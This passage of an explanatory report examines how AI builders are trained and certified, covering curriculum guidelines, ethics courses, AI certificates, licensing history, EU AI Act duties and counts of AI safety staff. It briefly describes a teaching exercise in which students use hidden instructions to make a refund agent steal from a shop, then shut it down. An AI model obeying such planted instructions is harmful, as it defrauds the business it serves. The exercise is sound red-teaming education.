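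Students seem to be responding to the weak market for junior developers, but those who chose another subject this year would not have graduated until about 2030. If employers want more beginners by then, there will be too few graduates, and good salaries may attract many new students who finish their degrees after demand has fallen again. Economists call this pattern a cobweb cycle, and it fits the booms and busts that Teitelbaum described.

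### Do courses match the jobs?

Wheeler complains that many graduate programmes in data science still teach students to fit models, while the job he is hiring for is mostly connecting existing language models to products. *Bridging the Skills Gap* (2025) reports that when staff at Northwestern University designed a course on building software with generative AI, they found only two other universities that had worked such tools into the structure of their teaching.

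Individual courses can change much faster than degrees. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell that had no policy on AI tools in 2023 and required students to use them by 2026. Students now build a language model from scratch. Pisan kept the older material on search and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

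Keeping some older material makes sense because fundamentals go out of date slowly. An engineer who learned probability in 2022 can still work out what to conclude from 300 trials without a failure, but a course on the best ways to prompt 2022 models would be nearly useless today. Wheeler himself expects applicants to know basic Python, even though AI tools can write almost all the code.

### What the curriculum guidelines require

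About once a decade, professional computing bodies publish joint guidelines for computer science degrees. The latest edition, CS2023, comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It lists core topics that every graduate should know and estimates that these topics take 270 classroom hours. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) compares these hours with those in the 2013 edition, which had two tiers of core topics. Programmes were supposed to cover all of the first tier and at least 80% of the second.

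| Area | 2013, first tier | 2013, second tier | CS2023, required of everyone | CS2023, for students who go deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 11 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Software engineering | 6 | 22 | 6 | 21 |

The new guidelines require more hours of AI and ethics, but they cut most of the required hours of software engineering, the area that covers testing in most depth. Programming courses also teach some testing, and a university can offer far more than the minimum. But a degree can meet the guidelines with six hours each of security and software engineering, which is 12 of the 270 required hours.

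Eaton and Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, explain the AI requirements that they helped to write. They count 16 hours because they include four that AI shares with other areas. Three of the 16 cover applications and their social effects, and students need to examine only one application. Eaton and Epstein say that every student should know how to clean data, where bias comes from, roughly how generative models work, and what problems of fairness, privacy and human oversight they raise. Their list does not include attacking a system, monitoring it in use or switching it off. The guidelines introduce every student to the concept of an AI agent, but the separate unit on agents is elective.

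CS2023 also places a unit on ethics and society in most of the other areas, such as security and databases, but sets no hours for them. ACM describes this as flexibility for teachers, though it also lets a department assume that someone else will teach ethics.

The guidelines are not binding. Eaton and Epstein say the guidelines heavily influence degrees worldwide, but Muzny and colleagues could not find documentation of any university that applied them to its whole curriculum. Eaton and Epstein had trouble writing advice that would last ten years. Language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, and had to be added.

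### Ethics in real syllabuses

Researchers have counted ethics courses far more often than safety courses. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checked the requirements of 250 computing degrees in 33 countries. A third of the degrees required a separate course on computing ethics, while 46.4% of the departments did not offer one. Among American public universities, 45.3% required one, compared with about a quarter of American private universities and about a quarter of universities in other countries.

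Among the American universities in a worldwide top 200 for computer science, those that required an ethics course ranked lower on average (120th) than those that offered none (65th). If leading AI companies recruit mainly from the highest-ranked departments, their new staff may be less likely than other graduates to have taken an ethics course.

Weichert and colleagues left out ethics teaching inside technical courses, but *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) included it. The paper found that 55% of a random sample of American bachelor's programmes required ethics in some form, and that accredited programmes were more likely to do so. ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees, expects graduates to make informed ethical judgements but does not require a separate ethics course.

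AI degrees do not do much better. Of the 66 AI majors whose requirements Muzny and colleagues could analyse, 37.9% required a course on AI ethics, as did 24.1% of the 87 minors. Ethics has historically been even rarer in technical courses. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a study by Saltz and colleagues that found ethics content in 12% of technical machine-learning courses. That study predates ChatGPT, so the share may have risen since.

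Many machine-learning engineers train at graduate level, where ethics is required less often than programme leaders think it should be. Georgia Tech reports that in Barkhuff's survey of graduate leaders at 81 American computing programmes, 72% thought master's degrees should require ethics and 46% said their institution required it.

### A lecture on ethics or practice in safety

A student can pass an ethics course without testing a system. In a lecture on the refund agent, a class might discuss whether the shop should replace its clerks, how the agent treats customers who write poor English, and who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. These are good questions, and a student who has never considered them may not think to test whether the agent treats customers who write poor English unfairly.

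In a practical class, the teacher would hand out a working copy of the agent with several hidden faults. Students would write test cases, calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, try to use hidden instructions to steal from the shop, and read a week of logs to find out when the losses began. Then they would switch the agent off and clear the queue of waiting customers. The teacher could grade them on how many faults they found.

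The ethics core in CS2023 is closer to lecture material than to practical training. ACM's *SEP CS Core* lists topics that include ethical theories, fallacies in argument and professional codes of conduct. Machine-learning courses come somewhat closer to safety practice, since they normally teach students to measure a model's errors on data that was not used to train it. Nobody seems to have counted how many courses also teach red-teaming, monitoring or incident drills.

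A few universities teach AI safety as a subject. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has taught a graduate course on it at Harvard, and Stanford has offered an introductory one. The best-known textbook is probably Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which includes a chapter on safety engineering drawn from older fields. These courses and the textbook prepare students for research on AI risks at least as much as for product work.

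Nobody seems to have published a total for how many students these courses reach, but it is probably small. If 50 American universities each taught such a course to 100 people a year, 5,000 students would take one, or about one student for every fifteen computing degrees in the Taulbee data.

### One required course or safety in every course?

A required safety course has a teacher who knows the subject, an exam and about 40 classroom hours, enough for students to build a system, break it and repair it. Employers and accreditors can also check for it easily. Its main weakness is that students may treat safety as a separate subject they can forget after the exam. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme grew partly out of this worry. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes how philosophers and computer scientists there jointly design short ethics sessions for existing technical courses.

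Teaching safety inside technical courses lets students learn about each safety problem alongside the relevant technique. Dougherty suggests a discussion after students have proved Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can check all programs for any interesting feature of their behaviour. The class could then ask which products are sold with promises that the theorem rules out. Fifteen minutes is enough for that discussion, but not for learning to attack an agent. One session in each of eight courses would total perhaps eight hours, and only if all eight teachers held it.

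Many computing teachers may be reluctant to teach ethics. In a survey that Weichert and colleagues describe, 40% agreed that it distracts students from core material, even though teachers who dislike ethics were probably less likely to respond. European universities that taught no ethics mostly blamed a lack of time and staff, and half cited a lack of expertise. Staffing is getting harder in America too. According to the Computing Research Association, 90% of the departments that responded lost at least one faculty member in 2025.

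A required practical course seems the better minimum for people who will build AI, because testing and monitoring take practice. Short sessions in other courses could then remind students to use those skills. Universities might not need to add a new course, since nearly a quarter of AI majors already require a final AI project along with general AI and machine learning. Before passing a project, teachers could require another team to attack it and its builders to fix the faults.

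### Does the teaching change what engineers do?

The evidence on ethics teaching is mixed, and hardly any of it concerns behaviour at work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies, including experiments by Horton and colleagues in which first-year students reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in handling it after a single session in a technical course. Extra sessions in the same term did not raise their confidence further. Scores dropped between terms and recovered after a new session, which supports spreading the teaching over several years. But these scores are students' ratings of themselves, and a student who feels confident about testing an agent can still miss a fault.

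Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their actual job searches. Nearly all came from universities that taught ethics in some form, yet ethical concerns ranked last among the six factors listed, and pay ranked first. One respondent said they would take "an internship from Satan" rather than become homeless. When the researchers told students that a company they had applied to did something they objected to, only 55% said they were less likely to apply.

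These results do not prove that ethics teaching fails, because the sample was small and self-selected and the survey had no comparison group of students who had not studied ethics. Choosing an employer also differs from testing a product, and a graduate who takes the best-paid job may still check the refund agent carefully.

Universities could measure how safety training affects engineering by randomly assigning some students to a practical safety course, giving everyone the same faulty agent a year later, and counting the faults each group finds. No published study seems to have done this, or to have followed graduates into their jobs to see whether they test more. Even if the trained students found more faults, they might not apply their training at work. In another study that Abdalla and colleagues cite, students were reluctant to value ethics when they believed that employers did not.

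## Do certificates or licences show that someone can build AI safely?

A degree shows little about whether an applicant has ever attacked an agent or shut one down, so an employer might look for a certificate instead. Most of the AI certificates on sale in 2026 show only that the holder can answer questions about risk, and nobody seems to have published evidence that holders build safer systems. A licence is stronger than a certificate because people cannot legally do the work without one. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general licence for people who build AI.

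### What the exams cover

Cloud and AI companies sell product certificates, which show that someone can use their tools. Governance certificates are for staff who write and enforce a company's rules on AI, and security certificates are for those who protect AI systems from attack. Auditors can also qualify to check organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Amazon's certificate for machine-learning engineers is a typical product certificate. In Amazon's outline for the exam's 2024 launch, preparing data carried 28% of the marks, developing models 26%, deployment 22%, and monitoring, maintenance and security 24%. The subjects are sensible, but the questions are largely about doing the work with Amazon's own services. A candidate might know which service detects a change in incoming data without knowing which changes would make an AI agent overpay refunds.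 Some product certificates are for people who use AI rather than develop it. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would certify ten million Americans by 2030, mainly in using AI at work.

The best-known governance certificate is probably the AIGP (Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional) from IAPP, an association that began with privacy staff. It has no prerequisites, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*. The exam covers the principles of AI governance, applicable laws and standards, and how to oversee the development and use of a system. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study and gives some sample questions. In one, candidates choose which three of five items a company should track once a model is in use. The options include data drift, a change over time in the data a model receives. A candidate who picks it knows that drift matters but may not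 know how to detect it. IAPP makes the much larger claim on its web page *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* that the certificate demonstrates that the holder "can ensure safety and trust".

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, offers managers the AAISM (Advanced in AI Security Management) certification. Candidates must already hold the CISM or the CISSP, two established security qualifications that normally require about five years' experience. ISACA's *Secure the Potential of Enterprise AI* (2026) also lists some experience of assessing, implementing and maintaining AI systems as a requirement. The exam has three parts, on governance, risk management, and technologies and controls. ISACA also has AI certificates for auditors and risk managers, and *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA plans to launch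 one for governance in early 2027.

The GAIPS (GIAC AI Platform Security) is more technical. GIAC, a certification body tied to the training company SANS, designed it for people who audit and secure applications built on language models. The topics GIAC lists include designing secure agents, and part of the exam is practical.

Several training companies offer a "lead auditor" qualification for ISO/IEC 42001. The exam from PECB, a Canadian certification body, covers the standard's requirements and how to plan, conduct and close an audit. Candidates who pass earn only a provisional title. The full title also requires five years' work experience and 300 hours of auditing. It is the only one of these qualifications that requires a set amount of practice in the job it certifies.

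The table compares the five. The AAISM's format and price come from *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*, a page by Trainocate, which sells courses for it. The GAIPS price comes from *Choosing the Right AI Security Certification*, a comparison by Practical DevSecOps, a competing vendor.

| Certificate | Kind | Needed beforehand | Exam | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Machine Learning Engineer – Associate | Product | Nothing, though Amazon advises a year's experience | 65 questions, 130 minutes | $150 |
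| AIGP | Governance | Nothing | 100 multiple-choice questions, 165 minutes | $799, or $649 for IAPP members |
| AAISM | Security | CISM or CISSP | 90 multiple-choice questions, 150 minutes | $599, or $459 for ISACA members |
| GAIPS | Security | Nothing | 54 questions, some practical, 120 minutes | About $1,000 |
| PECB's ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Audit | Nothing for the exam, experience for the full title | 80 multiple-choice questions, 180 minutes | About $1,000, usually plus a five-day course |

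Issuers rarely publish how many people hold each certificate. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports fewer than 4,000 AIGP holders worldwide but gives no source. If that figure is roughly right, holders would make up less than 1% of CSET's count even if all of them were American AI developers. Most are probably lawyers, privacy staff and compliance officers.

### Must any candidate make a working system safer?

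Of these five exams, only the GAIPS comes close to showing that someone can build AI safely. Its practical questions use a format called CyberLive, which GIAC's *Offensive AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT)* describes as tasks on virtual machines with real security tools and code. A candidate might have to find a weakness in a running application, or correct the setting that caused it. Completing such a task is much better evidence of skill than answering a multiple-choice question about a term like "data drift".

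But the exam also includes multiple-choice questions, and GIAC does not appear to publish how many of the 54 questions are practical. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) gives the pass mark as 65%, so a candidate can get 18 questions wrong and still pass. If all questions carry equal marks and no more than 18 are practical, someone could pass after failing every practical task.

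The exams are also limited by time. The GAIPS allows two hours for 54 questions, or just over two minutes each, and the AIGP and AAISM allow about 100 seconds a question. Testing and repairing the refund agent would take days, so exams this short can't reproduce that work. Longer practical exams are feasible. For years, the security company OffSec has given candidates nearly 24 hours to break into a set of machines, followed by a written report. An equivalent for safe AI engineering would give candidates a day to repair a faulty agent and mark them on how rarely it failed afterwards.

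According to GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs*, the GAIPS exam follows the objectives of a single SANS course, and candidates may bring reference material. Allowing reference material is sensible because engineers look things up at work. But passing an exam built around one course mainly shows that someone has learned that course, and SANS earns money from teaching it.

### People, organisations and products

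All the certificates in the table are for individuals. An organisation can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 if an outside auditor finds that it has a working system for managing AI, in which somebody is responsible for each risk, staff assess risks by a set procedure, and managers follow up on faults. The hospital could meet the standard and still run a scheduling assistant that confuses two patients with the same name. A good auditor would notice if nobody had tested the assistant, but she would not normally run the hundreds of trial bookings herself.

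A product certificate covers one system, often in one version. The maker of a high-risk AI system will have to assess whether it meets the law's requirements before selling it in the European Union, and for most uses the maker can do this without an outside body. Even a rigorous assessment goes out of date when the system changes. If the company that supplies the language model for the shop's refund agent replaces the model with a new version, a certificate for the old agent is no longer good evidence about the new one.

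An employer or customer can easily confuse the three. A company might advertise that a "certified professional" built its agent, but this means only that one member of the team passed an exam, perhaps before the agent existed.

### Do certified staff perform better?

No published study seems to compare the work of certified and uncertified AI engineers. Promoters of certificates tend to cite pay instead. AlgeriaTech, for example, promotes the AIGP by quoting a median American salary of $151,800. That figure doesn't show that people learned anything from the certificate, because it could be just as high if the people taking the exam were lawyers who were already well paid.

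Simply comparing certificate holders with everyone else would also be misleading. Every AAISM holder already has the CISM or CISSP, and therefore years of security experience, so holders would probably do better on average than other staff even if the AAISM exam were worthless. A fairer test would give people with similar experience the faulty-agent exercise that could also measure safety courses, and check whether those with higher exam scores did better. Issuers already have the scores and could run this study cheaply.

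Research on teachers gives some reason for caution about certificates. The economist Thomas Kane and colleagues found that pupils of certified and uncertified teachers in New York City made similar progress on average, but that progress varied widely between teachers with the same certification status. Teaching is very different from engineering, but the result shows that a requirement can seem sensible for decades and still be a poor guide to performance. Until better evidence exists, an employer learns more from a two-hour interview exercise with a faulty agent, or from a project the applicant can explain line by line, than from a certificate.

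### How the United States tried to license software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. Each state has its own board for licensing engineers, and a licence usually requires a degree, about four years' experience and two exams. No software engineering exam existed yet, so Texas licensed experienced people without one.

The ACM, which later helped write the CS2023 curriculum guidelines, opposed licensing software engineers. Its council concluded in 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve software quality problems. One practical problem was that the first of the two exams covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied. The ACM also worried that the public would take a licence as assurance of a competence that no exam could yet measure. In 2000 it withdrew from a joint effort with the IEEE Computer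 Society to define what software engineers should know, because the work had become too closely linked to licensing.

Supporters carried on without it. C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards wrote in favour of a national exam, and that the council that sets licensing exams for all the states agreed to develop one. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) names the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and NSPE itself (the society of licensed engineers) among the developers.

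The exam opened in 2013 and attracted few candidates. The national council, NCEES, counted 81 over five sittings, an average of about 16, and only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES discontinued the exam after April 2019.

Few people sat the exam because it took months of preparation and few needed the licence to do their jobs. State laws generally exempt engineers who work on their own company's products, and most programmers either do that or never call themselves engineers in the legal sense. The exam's failure shows that almost nobody seeks a licence the law doesn't require, but it is weak evidence about whether a compulsory licence would have improved software.

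### Would a licence work for AI?

Supporters of licensing emphasise accountability. A licensed engineer who approves a dangerous bridge can lose the right to practise, and NSPE's code of ethics obliges her to put public safety first and to alert the proper authority if someone overrules her in a way that endangers lives. AI engineers would benefit from similar backing, given the resistance from leaders that Deng and colleagues describe. Suppose the shop's manager wants to release the refund agent before anyone has tested it on discounted bundles. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature, he could not ask an unlicensed colleague to approve the release instead, and any licensed replacement would have the same duty to refuse.

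This protection would be imperfect, because the manager could look for a licence holder who signs anything, as some companies do in other professions, and the engineer would still depend on the manager for her salary. It would also work only if a signature were compulsory. The ACM's code of ethics already covers avoiding harm, but an engineer who breaks it can go on working.

Critics reply that no agreed body of knowledge exists for an exam to test, which seems true, at least in AI governance. In September 2026, more than two years after IAPP began certifying AI governance professionals, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* was still setting out who they are and what skills they need. Shepherd's *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current* (2026) reports that ISACA is updating its certificates faster because of AI. Renewal is a weak remedy because it can require little proof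 of current knowledge. According to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, certification lasts two years, after which holders need 20 credits of continuing education and a fee, but no new exam. ISACA members can earn credits by attending conference sessions.

The objection is weaker for engineering, because an exam could leave out this year's tools and cover the fundamentals of testing and containment, which change slowly. Medicine changes quickly too, but countries still license doctors.

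The effect on supply is easier to estimate, at least in principle. In the worked example of a labour market, 700 engineers filled 700 posts at a salary of $250,000. Suppose a licence keeps 90 people out at every level of pay, so that supply falls from 200 + 2w to 110 + 2w, where w is the salary in thousands of dollars:

1,700 − 4w = 110 + 2w, so w = 265

Pay rises to $265,000, which benefits the licence holders, but only 640 engineers have jobs. Employers lose 60 engineers, some of whom might have been testing systems. The public benefits only if the remaining 640 do safer work. A 2015 White House review found that most research on licensing showed no improvement in quality or safety, although quality is hard to measure and few of the studies covered work similar to engineering. Requiring fewer people to hold a licence would reduce both the rise in pay and the loss of engineers. If one developer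 in fifty had to hold a licence, the United States would need about 10,000 licence holders by CSET's count, and everyone else could work under their supervision.

One engineer signs the drawings for a bridge even though a team builds it, so teamwork alone does not justify the last argument against licensing, that no individual can answer for an AI system. The bridge engineer can rely on steel of a known strength because its maker tests it against a standard. But the engineer with the refund agent relies on a language model that another company trained, that she cannot inspect and that may change next month. No standard gives its failure rate on her customers' messages. If she had to guarantee that the agent would behave, she would either refuse every project or sign without knowing whether the guarantee was true.

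She could still reasonably take responsibility for what she controls. She can confirm that ordinary code enforces the $200 limit, that the agent cannot reach the stored password, that somebody checks a random sample each week and that the off switch works. Requiring a licence therefore looks defensible for people who approve safeguards in the most dangerous uses, but not for every AI developer, because there is little evidence that exams identify the people who build safely.

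### What European law requires of staff

European law instead puts the duty on companies. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act concerns "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. From February 2025, companies that supplied or used AI systems had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 4*. A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

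Lawmakers kept the duty but weakened it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that, under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, companies must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

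Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, confirms that companies can meet their duty under Article 4 without outside certification, a standard course or an AI officer. It warns that a lack of literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if somebody comes to harm, and advises companies to keep records of their training. Maundrill reports that in a 2025 ISACA poll of more than 3,000 people who work in fields such as audit and security, 32% said their organisations gave no employees any AI training. An organisation in the EU that uses AI but does nothing about AI literacy would probably be breaking the law.

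The rules on human oversight are more demanding. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support. The companies must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* notes that when a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

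The amendments did not change the wording on competence, as the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but they postponed the high-risk rules. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 26 applies to the people who oversee a system in use, who may have had no part in building it. It names no exam or qualification, so companies will have to decide what competence means for each system and defend that decision if a regulator asks. They will also have to give the overseer the power to overrule the system. If a recruiter understands how the ranking software goes wrong but her manager forbids her to overrule it, the company is not complying with Article 26, whatever certificates she holds.

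## How many people work on AI safety?

The most detailed public count of the AI safety field found about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. It probably missed several hundred people at AI companies and universities, and the field has grown since, so roughly 2,000 is a better estimate for the end of 2026. Neither figure includes engineers who make ordinary products safe, such as someone who tests a shop's AI refund agent.

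### McAleese's two counts

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In his first count, in 2022, the figures were about 300 and 100.

He began by listing 70 technical organisations, three of which had closed, and 49 non-technical ones. For each, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and the organisation's publications and the names on them. He called the final number for each "an intuitive guess". More than half of the technical organisations have five people or fewer. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50 technical staff. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

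Small counting errors matter because so few people work in the field. For example, a reader noticed that the research group Apart Research was listed twice with different staff numbers, and McAleese removed the duplicate.

He then fitted curves to the history of the field. The curve for technical FTEs grows by 21% a year, so the number doubles in about 3.6 years:

ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6

A straight line fitted the number of people in non-technical work well, and McAleese describes the growth as roughly 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls over time and the 30% can only be some kind of average.

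The non-technical total also grew fivefold between the two counts, probably partly because the second list was broader. Some of the increase is real, since the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs on the list, opened only in 2024. But organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the non-technical FTEs in his published table, nearly three times the non-technical total he counted that year.

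The same problem affects his check on the earlier forecast. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% fewer than the 604 he later counted. The 604 is also an estimate, though he calls it the "true value", and it comes from a longer list of organisations. Part of the gap may be people who were already working in 2022 at organisations he had not yet found.

### Has the field really grown by 21% a year?

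McAleese drew the curve by assuming that each organisation had its present number of staff in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010, so its 30 safety researchers appear on the graph from that year. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people worldwide were doing this research then, compared with about 50 on the graph. McAleese agreed that the graph's figure was too high and said the assumption of constant staffing was the reason.

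Back-dating also distorts the growth rate because it assumes that existing organisations never grow, so all growth has to come from new ones. Adding up the technical organisations that existed in 2022 gives 386 FTEs for that year, although McAleese counted only about 300 at the time. Growth from 386 to 604 in three years is 16% a year, which is probably too low because it ignores hiring at existing organisations. Growth from 300 to 604 is 26% a year, which is probably too high because the list got longer. The fitted 21% lies between them and will do as a working figure.

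Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his new graph shows more than 100. Perhaps he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years. If so, he must still be missing others, and the reader put the likely undercount at 50 to 100%.

McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model. In the old model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. Applying the old model to the new list gives about 34 FTEs for 2016, which is still below 50. The change of model can therefore explain the whole revision for 2016, so the revision is poor evidence that the present count is too low. The AI companies provide better evidence.

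### Safety staff at the AI companies

One reader was surprised by how few people were listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team now had at least 40 people. McAleese said he had based his estimates partly on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He accepted that he might have underestimated the numbers at these fast-growing companies.

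He also conceded that many other employees may do safety work part of the time. If 100 engineers at a company each spend one day a week on it, they add 20 FTEs, which is half his estimate for Anthropic. None of these engineers would be listed on a safety team's page.

AI safety work seems to be spreading. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that two years earlier, Google DeepMind's main group working on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, did much of the company's work on severe risks from its most advanced models. Now a "huge number of teams across Google" share that work. Shah and Farquhar give no headcount, and one would be difficult to produce. When the group was smaller, one of its members said that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries.

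The boundaries of safety work at OpenAI have also shifted. When its head of safety was reported to be leaving in July, the role was due to pass to an executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

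No frontier company seems to publish a regular count of its safety staff, and the nearest thing for 2026 is a columnist's estimate. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The number per company ranges from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

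Olson's figure for OpenAI is about 13 times McAleese's. Hiring explains some of the difference, but different definitions must explain more of it. As Mentat points out, the column doesn't define "safety role", so it could include policy staff and people who moderate ChatGPT use. Much of that work is useful but not aimed at serious risks from AI.

If all 373 belong in the technical count, however, they would replace the 85 people McAleese lists at the three of these companies he covers. His technical total would then rise from 604 to 892, or by 48%. The companies alone therefore make an undercount of about half plausible, although some of the increase comes from hiring since 2025.

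### Who else the list misses

McAleese's method may also undercount university researchers. It finds research groups that call their work AI safety, so it can miss a professor who studies the same problems under another name. He may also have underestimated the size of the groups he found. He estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18.

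The technical list includes only one Chinese group, a 10-person team at Peking University, although China publishes more AI research than any other country. Nobody seems to have counted Chinese safety researchers properly.

The list also overcounts some people, mainly in non-technical work. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which also studies AI's place in ethics and culture. Someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The argument that the list undercounts people is therefore stronger for technical research than for policy.

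### Why 80,000 Hours counts several thousand

*Loss of control*, by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger estimate of "a few thousand people" now working on major AI risks. It cites the total of 1,100 but says this may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that openly describe their work as AI safety. That isn't quite true of McAleese's list, which also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and other bodies with much wider interests, but he certainly looked for safety organisations first.

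The larger figure covers more kinds of work. 80,000 Hours says that not everyone it counts focuses on power-seeking AI, or systems that might try to gain control. A biologist who works on keeping AI from helping people make weapons could reasonably count as working on a major AI risk, but she may work at a biosecurity institute that McAleese had no reason to search.

In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* estimated that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It added about 800 people in complementary roles, a figure it described as highly uncertain. Including them in the definition of the field triples the total to about 1,200.

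| Who counts | Number | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs at AI safety organisations | about 400 | McAleese | 2022 |
| People working directly on existential risk from AI | about 400 | *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* | January 2023 |
| The same, plus complementary roles | about 1,200 | *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* | January 2023 |
| FTEs at AI safety organisations, from a longer list | about 1,100 | McAleese | 2025 |
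| Full-time safety staff at four AI companies | about 373 | Olson, as summarised by Mentat | March 2026 |
| People working on major AI risks | a few thousand | 80,000 Hours | 2025 or later |

Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. If the technical total for 2025 was between 900 and 1,200, another year of 21% growth would bring it to between 1,100 and 1,450. Non-technical work, growing at 30% from 500, would reach 650. The combined total would be 1,750 to 2,100 FTEs, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Fellowships alone were expected to train about 2,000 people this year, so the total depends heavily on how many of them stay in the field.

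### One safety researcher for every 865 developers

Dividing CSET's 519,000 American AI developers by McAleese's 600 technical specialists gives 865 developers for each specialist. This ratio is very rough because it compares one country's developers with the whole world's safety researchers, and a count of people with a count of full-time equivalents. Dividing the estimate of two to five million developers worldwide by 1,100 to 1,450 specialists gives roughly 1,400 to 4,500 developers for each specialist.

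Even an exact ratio of safety specialists to developers would not measure how safely companies build their products. An engineer who runs hundreds of trial bookings on a hospital's scheduling assistant counts only as a developer, although she does more for that hospital's patients than any specialist. If every developer in the country learned to test as carefully, the ratio would stay the same.

The number of safety specialists doesn't need to rise in step with the number of developers. Once a researcher has published a method for detecting deception in a model, ten thousand engineers can use it as easily as ten. The work of applying the method does grow with the number of developers, but that work is mostly engineering.

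For risks from the most powerful models, it is more useful to compare staff numbers within the companies that train them. By Olson's count, about one in 30 employees at the four companies works full-time on safety. The share among technical staff could be higher, since the other 29 include salespeople and lawyers.

The trend may matter more than the current level. A reader of McAleese's post argued that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than safety research. If the number of capabilities researchers grew by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would halve in just over six years. The reader's evidence was growth in company staff and in machine-learning papers. Neither counts capabilities researchers directly, so the claim that capabilities research is growing faster is more believable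 than the specific rates.

### How many would be enough?

The AI safety field looks very small next to other causes. 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. A reader of McAleese's post brought up renewable energy, which employs 16.2 million people. Another reader objected, fairly, that those are not research jobs, since most of them involve building and running equipment rather than designing it. These comparisons also don't show that the field is too small.

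A reply in the same discussion said it was hard to choose a fair comparison at all, because the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took Newton. It went on to list four modern projects that seemed closer to AI safety in being technical and focused:

| Project | People |
|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | about 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics |
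| Human Genome Project | about 3,000 researchers |
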